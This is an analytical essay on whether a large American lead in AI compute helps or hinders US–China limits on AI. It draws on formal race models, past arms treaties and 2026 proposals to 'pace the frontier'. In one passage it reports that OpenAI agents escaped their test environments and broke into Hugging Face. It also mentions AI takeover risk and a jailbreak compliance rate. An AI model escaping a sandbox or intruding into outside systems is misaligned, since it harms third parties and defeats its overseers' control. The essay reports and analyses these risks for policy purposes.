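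## Race models and past arms agreements: does a large lead help or hinder?

A large American lead gives both countries some reasons to accept limits on AI and other reasons to refuse them. Formal models of technology races help show which reasons are likely to prevail, and past arms agreements offer a rough test of those models.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that several later papers extend. Teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down:

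Score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a team that succeeds is worth 1 − e, where e is the hostility between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

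Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard. It therefore has no reason to overtake if:

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the laggard to try to overtake it, so its safety is the lead divided by the hostility (Δ ÷ e), up to a maximum of 1. With hostility of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, its safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Raising the lead to 0.6 reduces that chance to 25 per cent, and halving the hostility instead reduces it to 50 per cent.

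Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. Information usually makes it more dangerous too. Applying the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1.5 gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, hostility 1 | Two teams, hostility 0.5 | Five teams, hostility 1 |
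|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

Teams are safest when they know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because none of them knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones gamble. Knowing everyone's capabilities stops a team that is far behind from gambling but makes a close race more dangerous, so it can raise or lower the total risk.

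### Luck, hostility and desperate laggards

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. The odds of winning depend on the difference between two states' scores and on how decisive the race is. A score lead of 0.2 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 5, and 98 per cent if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds. In the paper's main example, publishing every state's capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

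Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of a wrongly perceived gap. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The Americans built quickly in response, and when they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. The episode fits the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases as illustrations, so the cases are a weak test of it.

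A lead doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose between using a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this kind of behaviour, as participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

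It is unclear which of these situations describes the United States and China. China has perhaps a seventh of America's compute, but its released models are only months behind. The race is fairly close if winning depends on the quality of the best model, but the gap is wide if it depends on how many AI systems each country can run to do research. The two governments may also disagree about how close the race is, and each will choose its precautions according to what it believes.

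Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a choice between racing and pausing, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if the winner raced. Each state compares the cost of losing control of AI with the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. In a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty, their formulas give these thresholds for joining a mutual pause:

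| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Cost at which the leader pauses | Cost at which the laggard pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 73% | Any cost | 1.57 |

As the lead grows, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. This is partly because the model, oddly, still has a winner after both sides pause, and it is probably the leader. The leader can so take full precautions and keep most of its advantage, while the laggard gives up its best chance of overtaking. A real pause that gave the laggard more would change the result, so the terms of the pause matter as much as the size of the lead.

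### What each side would accept

A government should accept an agreement only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by racing. Measured as fractions of the total prize, the condition for either side is:

share of benefits × (1 − risk under agreement) − cost of inspection ≥ chance of winning × (1 − risk of racing) − cost of racing

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the prize is worth 100 points to either side and the winner of a race takes all of it. Racing has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and an agreement reduces that to 10 per cent. Inspection costs each side 5 points, and racing costs nothing extra. If the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning:

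Leader: share × 90 − 5 ≥ 0.7 × 70, so it needs at least 60 per cent

Follower: share × 90 − 5 ≥ 0.3 × 70, so it needs at least 29 per cent

These minimum shares are the two sides' prices. They change as the lead grows:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's price | Follower's price | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 70% | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| 90% | 76% | 13% | 11% |

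The lead affects what each side gets from a deal, but not whether a deal is possible. The chances of winning drop out when the two conditions are added together, because they always sum to 1. A deal is possible if the agreement reduces risk by more than the burden of inspection. Here, the reduction is 20 points and the burden is 10.

However, governments can't divide the benefits of AI this neatly. In the example, a leader with more than a 57 per cent chance of winning would refuse an equal split, so equal caps might fail. If benefits followed compute, freezing a seven-to-one compute ratio would give the follower 12.5 per cent, which it would refuse even with only a one-in-ten chance of winning. Negotiators would need a formula between equal caps and a frozen ratio, the two most obvious options.

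A lead can also rule out a deal by making the race safer. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning and can take enough precautions to cut the risk of racing to 15 per cent, an agreement gains the two sides only 5 points and still loses them 10. No division of the benefits would then satisfy both. The result in Armstrong and colleagues therefore has a drawback, because the conditions that make a race less dangerous also make an agreement less valuable. If the laggard is desperate, as in Stafford and colleagues, a lead increases the danger and there is more to gain from a deal.

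One way to compensate the follower is to share knowledge. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime offers help with civilian reactors. When the rewards of being first are high, this pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. Sharing is presumably riskiest for a leader with a narrow lead, because its help could put the follower in front.

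### Promises when power is shifting

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes what political scientists call a commitment problem, which better terms can't easily solve. Two states might both prefer a settlement to a fight, but if one is growing stronger, it can't credibly promise to keep the terms once it has the power to demand better ones. The declining state may therefore decide to fight while it still has the advantage.

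To extend the illustration above to a technology race, suppose that the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning today but expects 70 per cent in a few years, because the follower is building more chip factories. Both sides would now prefer an 80–20 split of the benefits to racing. But the follower will later demand at least 29 per cent, leaving the leader at most 71 per cent, less than the 76 per cent it needs to do as well as it would by racing now. If most of the benefits will come after the follower can renegotiate, the leader should race now.

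A widening gap creates the same problem for the follower. If the leader's chance of winning is about to rise from 70 to 90 per cent, the follower needs 29 per cent today but could keep no more than 24 per cent later. Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030, which put the American lead in compute at three to 17 times, include both situations. A large but stable lead may therefore be easier to negotiate over than a smaller one that is changing fast. Treaties can set dates for revising their terms, but that helps only if each side trusts the other to keep to the revised terms.

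Cheating adds another time limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. In the model, catching up takes 12 months rather than six, because much of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

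Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. After two years it needs only 5.7 months to catch up, even though the visible gap between the models has not changed. In Gan's main example, both sides are willing to pay for enough monitoring as long as the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. The agreement therefore works until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32.

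The size of the lead affects the result in two ways:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |
| Leader expects 55% of control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% of control after a race | 2.9 |

A lead in compute helps an agreement by giving the leader time to react to cheating, but a lead in expected power after a race hurts it by reducing what the follower gains from cooperating. Gan changes these leads one at a time. A bigger compute lead would probably change both, so the model doesn't show which effect is stronger. Its figures in months come from assumed payoffs and are not forecasts.

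### Openness and security

The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* points out that the information that proves compliance with an arms agreement can also reveal a state's other capabilities or targets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the other side without threatening the inspected state's security, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

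In the illustration, suppose that the follower loses 20 points from inspection instead of 5 because of what it would reveal. The total loss from inspection is then 25 points, more than the 20 that the agreement saves, so no terms would leave both sides better off.

The weaker side often has more to lose from openness. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects monitoring to be harder to combine with security when forces are relatively small. A state with a few hidden missiles can lose its whole deterrent if inspectors learn where they are, while one with thousands can't. Similarly, a full Chinese declaration of data centres could expose smuggled chips and help American officials find the suppliers. The more China depends on getting around export controls, the more it would lose from such a declaration.

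Too little openness is also a problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can race or keep pace with safety research. The companies can sustain joint restraint only if each values it at least as much as racing. Hidden internal models make this harder because a company that cheats can gain a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Openness about capabilities may therefore be necessary once there is an agreement to protect, even though it may be dangerous in an unrestrained race.

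### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, though it had only about nine. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to finished plants. Its inspectors would have free access to every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls set up later. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan was never adopted.

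The Soviet Union's alternative to a deal was to build its own bomb, and this was a much better option than many Americans realised. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought a Soviet bomb might take as long as 20 years, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and spies helped it along. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did. Historians still disagree about how much Baruch's strict terms mattered, but Holloway's account suggests that gentler terms would not have secured an agreement.

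All three obstacles were present. The leader overestimated its lead and so demanded too much. The follower had to trust a rival that would disarm last, and it had to open its secretive country to foreign inspectors.

The comparison with chips is weakest on supply. The Soviet Union could find uranium and build reactors without American permission, whereas China still needs foreign memory and chipmaking equipment. Washington therefore has more influence over how well China would do without an agreement. But China already has models close to the frontier, while the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946.

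### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

The United States ended the First World War with the strongest economy and a huge battleship-building programme. It could have outbuilt both Britain and Japan. Instead, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American ships, about half of them unfinished. The resulting treaty limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy.

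America's advantage was mostly potential. Congress did not want to pay for the ships, so the cost of racing mattered much more than in the illustration above. Japan accepted a lower ratio because its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed Japan could not win a building race. Sadao Asada's history of the Japanese navy, *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), describes how bitterly other officers opposed him. In return for accepting the ratio, Japan also received a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions and knew that its delegates could settle for 60 per cent of the American total instead of the 70 per cent they were demanding.

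A large potential lead helped here, because it made racing hopeless for the follower while the leader was willing to stop. But the navies began competing in cruisers instead, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty, because its leaders had come to see the ratio as a humiliation.

Battleships were easier to limit than chips. They took years to build in a few known shipyards, so the parties could manage without inspectors. A limit on tonnage also stayed largely effective for a decade, but a limit on training compute weakens every year as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

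### The test ban, 1963

By 1963 the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. That August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests, which the United States continued on a large scale.

The American nuclear lead made the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty easier to defend in Washington. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would prolong American technological superiority, because it allowed only underground tests, which were harder and which the United States had more experience with. Khrushchev accepted it anyway. The Soviet Union had just completed a large series of atmospheric tests, both governments were shaken by the Cuban missile crisis, and radioactive fallout had become a public issue. In *A Constructed Peace*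 (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg also connects the treaty to a wider settlement that kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. So the Soviet Union gained things that had little to do with the balance of warheads.

The negotiations also illustrate the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, so a ban on them needed no inspectors. A ban on underground tests required inspections because seismometers could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev, who suspected espionage, would allow no more than three. The two sides dropped the complete ban and signed a partial one that they could verify from a distance.

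Unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, a training run leaves no fallout to detect. Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling towers, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The test ban is therefore a poor guide to limits on training, though it may be a better guide to choosing limits that each side can check for itself. The ban also failed to stop countries outside it from testing. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

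### Strategic arms near parity

In June 1967 President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. The United States then had far more long-range missiles, and Kosygin refused. By the time talks began in November 1969, the Soviet Union had almost caught up. The talks led to two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side only two small defensive sites. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with more launchers and the United States with more bombers and warheads.

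*Détente and Confrontation* (1985), a history of the period by Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, treats Soviet parity as an important condition for the talks. A freeze in 1967 would have kept the Soviet Union behind, much as a freeze on compute shares would keep China behind today. But other things had changed too, since satellites could now count missile silos and the cost of missile defences worried both governments. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration had several aims in the missile defence treaty, including advantage over the Soviet Union as well as stability, even though the American lead was by then small.

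Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. The 1972 agreement left warheads unlimited, and both sides added thousands. Regular inspections on each other's territory began only with the treaties of 1987 and 1991. An American assessment of the 1991 treaty's verification system, cited by Gan, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered and responding in time. Cheating with a few extra missiles would have mattered little when each side had thousands of warheads, but a hidden AI cluster could matter much more if it gave one side a decisive breakthrough.

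Two of these agreements, in 1922 and 1963, came when one side had a large actual or potential lead, so parity isn't necessary. The agreements that succeeded required little intrusive inspection and left the follower other ways to compete: cruisers after 1922, underground tests after 1963 and extra warheads after 1972. The failed Baruch Plan would have closed off the whole technology. Four cases can't establish a rule, and they leave out other influences. Changes of leadership and social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). But these cases suggest that a leader can more easily get limits on part of a competition than a freeze on all of it.

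AI's military and civilian uses may be harder to separate. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the difficulty of limiting a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. A missile silo has only one purpose, but the same chips can be used to design weapons, run a chatbot or train a successor model. In 1922 the United States gave up battleships that few Americans wanted to pay for, whereas a broad limit on compute would affect a business in which American companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars.

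## Can the United States use its lead to slow down or bargain?

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to IFP, the request rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good response. IFP found some evidence for the first claim. For example, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. It thought the other two claims relied more on qualitative arguments, but it considered the risks serious enough to prepare for.

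Events that summer strengthened the case. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably.

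Anton Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Parrack's example is a cap on the compute that companies use for R&D. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposes controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. IFP would set danger thresholds in advance and shift resources to safety work and deployment if research crossed one. All three measures would slow research rather than the use of existing models.

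### Room for caution

Parrack, who wrote the paper for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would cost the United States its lead. The argument has four steps:

1. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.
2. More compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally.
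3. An American lab could therefore slow down a good deal and still keep up with a Chinese one.
4. The compute it saved could go to safety, security and deployment.

The ninefold figure is between the seven to one by location and the 14 to one by ownership. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute may make research about 1.9 times as fast, if the two labs have equally capable models. If speed depends on compute raised to some power a:

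3.5ᵃ = 1.9

a = log 1.9 ÷ log 3.5 ≈ 0.51

Research speed is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of compute. Quadrupling a lab's compute would double its speed.

An American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with 1 ÷ 3.5, or 29 per cent, of its research compute. This is true whatever the exponent is, because equal compute gives equal speed. The exponent determines how much speed the American lab would give up:

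| Exponent | Speed advantage at full compute | Speed given up by matching the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 31% |
| 0.51 | 1.9 times | 47% |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 58% |

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a cut of about this size. In their example, an American company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and uses most of the difference to serve customers. If it began with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese lab that kept spending 64 per cent, the two would do research at almost exactly the same speed. Under the stricter cap of 15 per cent in Larsen and Dean's main estimate, the American company would work at about 90 per cent of the Chinese lab's speed and lose a little over a month of its lead each year. They estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway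 acceleration as AI improves itself) by a year. They think that is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

The past year suggests that Parrack's formula leaves something out. If American labs did research 1.9 times as fast and nothing leaked, their lead would have grown by almost 11 months in that time, but Freedom Frequency's *America and China* still put it at six to nine months in November 2026. Perhaps compute matters less than Parrack thinks, or American companies are holding back more of their progress. Copying is also a likely reason. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that labs with a lot of compute made many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, and that labs with less compute may be able to replicate them.

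If Chinese progress depends partly on American work, an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal, as Lifland and colleagues point out. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into those developed at home and those derived from America. If 40 per cent of Chinese progress came from copying the American frontier, and the frontier slowed to half its speed, Chinese progress would fall by a fifth. Nobody has measured the real percentage, and an American slowdown would do nothing about smuggled chips.

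Parrack also suggests that pacing may not slow development at all, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. These delays are a good reason for some extra care. But if caution saved as much time as it took, companies would need much less persuading to adopt it.

### Pooled compute, failed controls and stolen models

The Chinese government could respond by pooling its companies' compute. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips, while OpenAI used 1.7 million. If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.51, a Chinese project with all 2.8 million would do research about 27 per cent faster than OpenAI. But China would have to shut down its shopping sites and video apps to free that much compute. If China could spare only half of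 its compute, OpenAI would be about 12 per cent faster.

That is still a much smaller margin than 1.9 times, and pacing would quickly use it up. The United States could also pool compute. If its five leading developers combined the 6.1 million H100-equivalents they used, they would do research more than twice as fast as a Chinese project with 1.4 million. But American companies compete with one another, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. Pooling therefore weakens the case for one company slowing down more than it weakens the case for a national slowdown.

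The United States would also have less room to slow down if export controls failed. In the lowest of Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030, the compute gap is only three to one. If the gap between individual labs shrank in proportion, it would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2, and an American lab would need 86 per cent of its research compute to keep up. The United States can slow down much more easily now than it could then. This is a reason to keep the controls during a slowdown, and perhaps to start the slowdown early.

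Theft could erase the lead in models immediately. IFP says well-resourced state hackers can already steal model weights, and *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July through two employees' accounts. A thief would get the model but not the chips, so by Parrack's formula the American lab would still do research 1.9 times as fast as the thief. Even so, the lab would need about nine months at full speed, with no room for caution, to rebuild an eight-month lead, and a second theft would erase it again.

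Parrack and Harjas both see this as a reason to slow down until labs are secure. They have a point, because racing gives spies more valuable models to steal. The danger is greatest if a company automates AI research before it can protect the system doing that research.

Even if China caught up in models, Parrack argues, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, an argument that Lennart Heim had made in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Parrack goes further and says that if China devoted half its compute to R&D and American labs matched it, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment:

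(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

This calculation counts the compute needed to match China only once. If five American labs each matched the whole Chinese effort, the ratio would be 13. Matching the whole effort would also take most of OpenAI's compute, rather than the small fraction Parrack suggests, unless each lab had to match only one Chinese competitor. Either way, the United States would have far more AI workers than China, which could help it defend against attacks by Chinese systems of similar quality.

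### Leverage over Beijing

The United States has leverage over China only if it can give or withhold something China wants enough to accept limits in return. IFP, Anthropic and Amodei all expect a larger lead to increase that leverage, for somewhat different reasons.

IFP wants a larger lead for time as well as leverage. It puts the present lead at about eight months and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. It thinks that also tightening chip controls a great deal could, at best, extend the lead past two years, which means the controls would have to add at least nine months. But IFP also says that developers with less compute benefit less from distillation, so the two gains probably overlap and the total is optimistic.

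IFP still recommends talks with China. It estimates that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would eventually bring dangerous capabilities within reach of Chinese companies no matter how long the American lead was. Both countries would then share the risks and a reason to manage them. That shared interest is a better reason to expect Chinese cooperation than American leverage is, because it doesn't require Beijing to give in.

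Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its controls and is 12 to 24 months ahead of China in 2028, which gives it "significant leverage" over China on AI governance and trade. In the second, China stays only months behind, companies in both countries rush out models without enough testing, and governments avoid regulation for fear of losing.

In the simple lag model used earlier, a 12-month lead requires a ninefold compute gap and a 24-month lead requires an 81-fold one. Rhodium Group's widest gap for 2030 is 17-fold, which would give a lead of about 15 months. Reaching the upper half of Anthropic's range would therefore require much more than strict enforcement of existing rules.

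Anthropic also presents evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is a good reason to want Chinese companies to change, but it doesn't show that they would if the United States were further ahead.

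Amodei is more willing to slow down than Anthropic was in May. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. It also calls for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", but rejects a complete stop, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Keeping the controls whatever China does weakens the argument that they give the United States leverage, because China would gain no chips by agreeing to limits and lose none by refusing. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with a promise not to carry it out when the other side complies.

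The United States could also offer to share safety methods, warn China about software flaws that American models find, or slow its own research if China did the same. A Chinese government that feared an American breakthrough might value a promise to slow down more than chips, and that promise would become more valuable as the American lead grew.

However, the argument for a unilateral slowdown weakens this offer. If the United States can safely pace its research without China, and its own companies are asking to do so, Beijing can expect American restraint without offering anything in return. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accepts that the United States can slow down and stay ahead, but says Washington should make sure that China holds back too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work.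 On Parrack's numbers it could work for a while, but it would be a weak opening position in a negotiation. The United States could instead start with a modest slowdown and offer a larger one in return for Chinese limits.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place, so they would threaten to restrict trade to get one. This would put more pressure on China than restricting chips alone. But in 2025, when American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent, China restricted exports of rare earths and the two governments soon agreed a truce. Because carrying out the threat would hurt American factories, it may not stay credible for the years that an AI agreement would have to last.

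Tighter controls would benefit Anthropic by weakening its Chinese competitors, which sell cheaper models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown would come at a convenient time. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is presumably part of its appeal. But OpenAI and SpaceX also welcomed coordinated pacing, though they had less reason to preserve the companies' current ranking. IFP sells no AI models, but it was campaigning for tighter chip controls well before the employees' letter.

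### Why both sides might refuse

A leader that expects to win may see little reason to negotiate. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. A year later the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it does accept some forms of cooperation. But a cap on research would be harder to accept, because it would take away part of the American advantage, which a hotline barely affects.

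The danger of losing control of AI could change this calculation, because a lead does not protect a country from its own systems. American companies now have the most capable models, so an accident is more likely to happen to them first. If officials came to believe this, they would see more to gain from an agreement, even with a very large lead. The September proposals suggest that several company heads already believe it.

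China's first reason for refusing is the purpose of the controls. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Xi Jinping complained the next year that Western countries had subjected China to "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". The Global AI Governance Initiative that China launched in October 2023 opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". If the United States also offers to limit AI for everyone's safety, Beijing has some reason to suspect that the offer is another way to keep China behind.

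Chinese experts who want cooperation have made a related complaint. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that while the science was advancing, "the relationship is falling in the wrong direction", making it harder to manage risks together. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who said of its Claude Mythos Preview model that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Such fear could make an agreement more attractive, but it could also persuade Beijing to spend whatever it takes to catch up.

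Beijing has tried to build its own chip supply. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China must "recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts" in AI. But China's large chip programmes began years before the American controls, as Anthropic points out, so the controls may have strengthened the policy but didn't create it.

China might accept a limit on frontier AI research if it didn't think it was giving up its chance to catch up militarily. Kyle Chan, an American analyst, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers care less about building artificial general intelligence than about using AI throughout manufacturing, healthcare and government. A limit on frontier research alone would leave most of those uses untouched, so it would hurt China's plans much less than a limit on total compute.

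### Jensen Huang's case for dependence

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argued instead that America should want Chinese AI researchers to use American technology. He said they made up about half of the world's total. Software written for Nvidia's chips doesn't run easily on anyone else's, so every Chinese company that builds on Nvidia's chips becomes harder for Huawei to win over. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure, because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years.

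Chinese dependence on American chips would give the United States some leverage in theory, since it could threaten to stop supplies. But chips work for years after delivery, so a cutoff would take time to have an effect. China could also stockpile them, as its companies did with foreign memory. And China would have to accept the dependence. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times later reported that the remark had offended Chinese leaders and helped persuade officials to discourage purchases of the H20.

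China has pursued self-reliance both when the United States refused to sell it chips and when the United States offered to, so the push for self-reliance alone doesn't prove that either American approach has failed.

Huang had a commercial interest in selling to China, which provided about $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, or 13 per cent. In *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), the Foreign Policy Research Institute compares the Chinese market's pull on him to that of Tolkien's ring. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he also opposed pacing AI development. *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (Fedasiuk, 2026) would apply the policy of dependence to every country except China. That would keep most of the commercial benefit but give the United States no leverage over China.

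### The risk of sabotage

China might respond to a large American lead with something worse than refusal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that if one state tried to gain permanent dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. They might start with spying and cyberattacks and end with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and says it could discourage such attempts.

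*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the main assumption behind a race to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. People who favour racing usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But if China's leaders believe this too, they have a strong reason to attack before they lose. A race also makes it more likely that someone will lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States should prefer mutual restraint, as long as each side can trust the other to hold back.

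Both arguments assume that the follower would notice the danger in time and be able to stop it, but it could fail at either. AI progress has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch to serve as a warning, and the American lead makes sabotage harder. If the United States has about 36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, its largest known site, Colossus 2, contains only 4 per cent of them. China would have to destroy many sites, which would mean war, or corrupt the software, which might delay the United States by only a few months. A government that expected to lose everything might still take the risk.

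In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American strength would deter aggression. That is plausible once the lead is secure, but China's incentive to attack would be strongest shortly before then. A slowdown could reduce that incentive if China could verify it.

### American rules in place of a treaty

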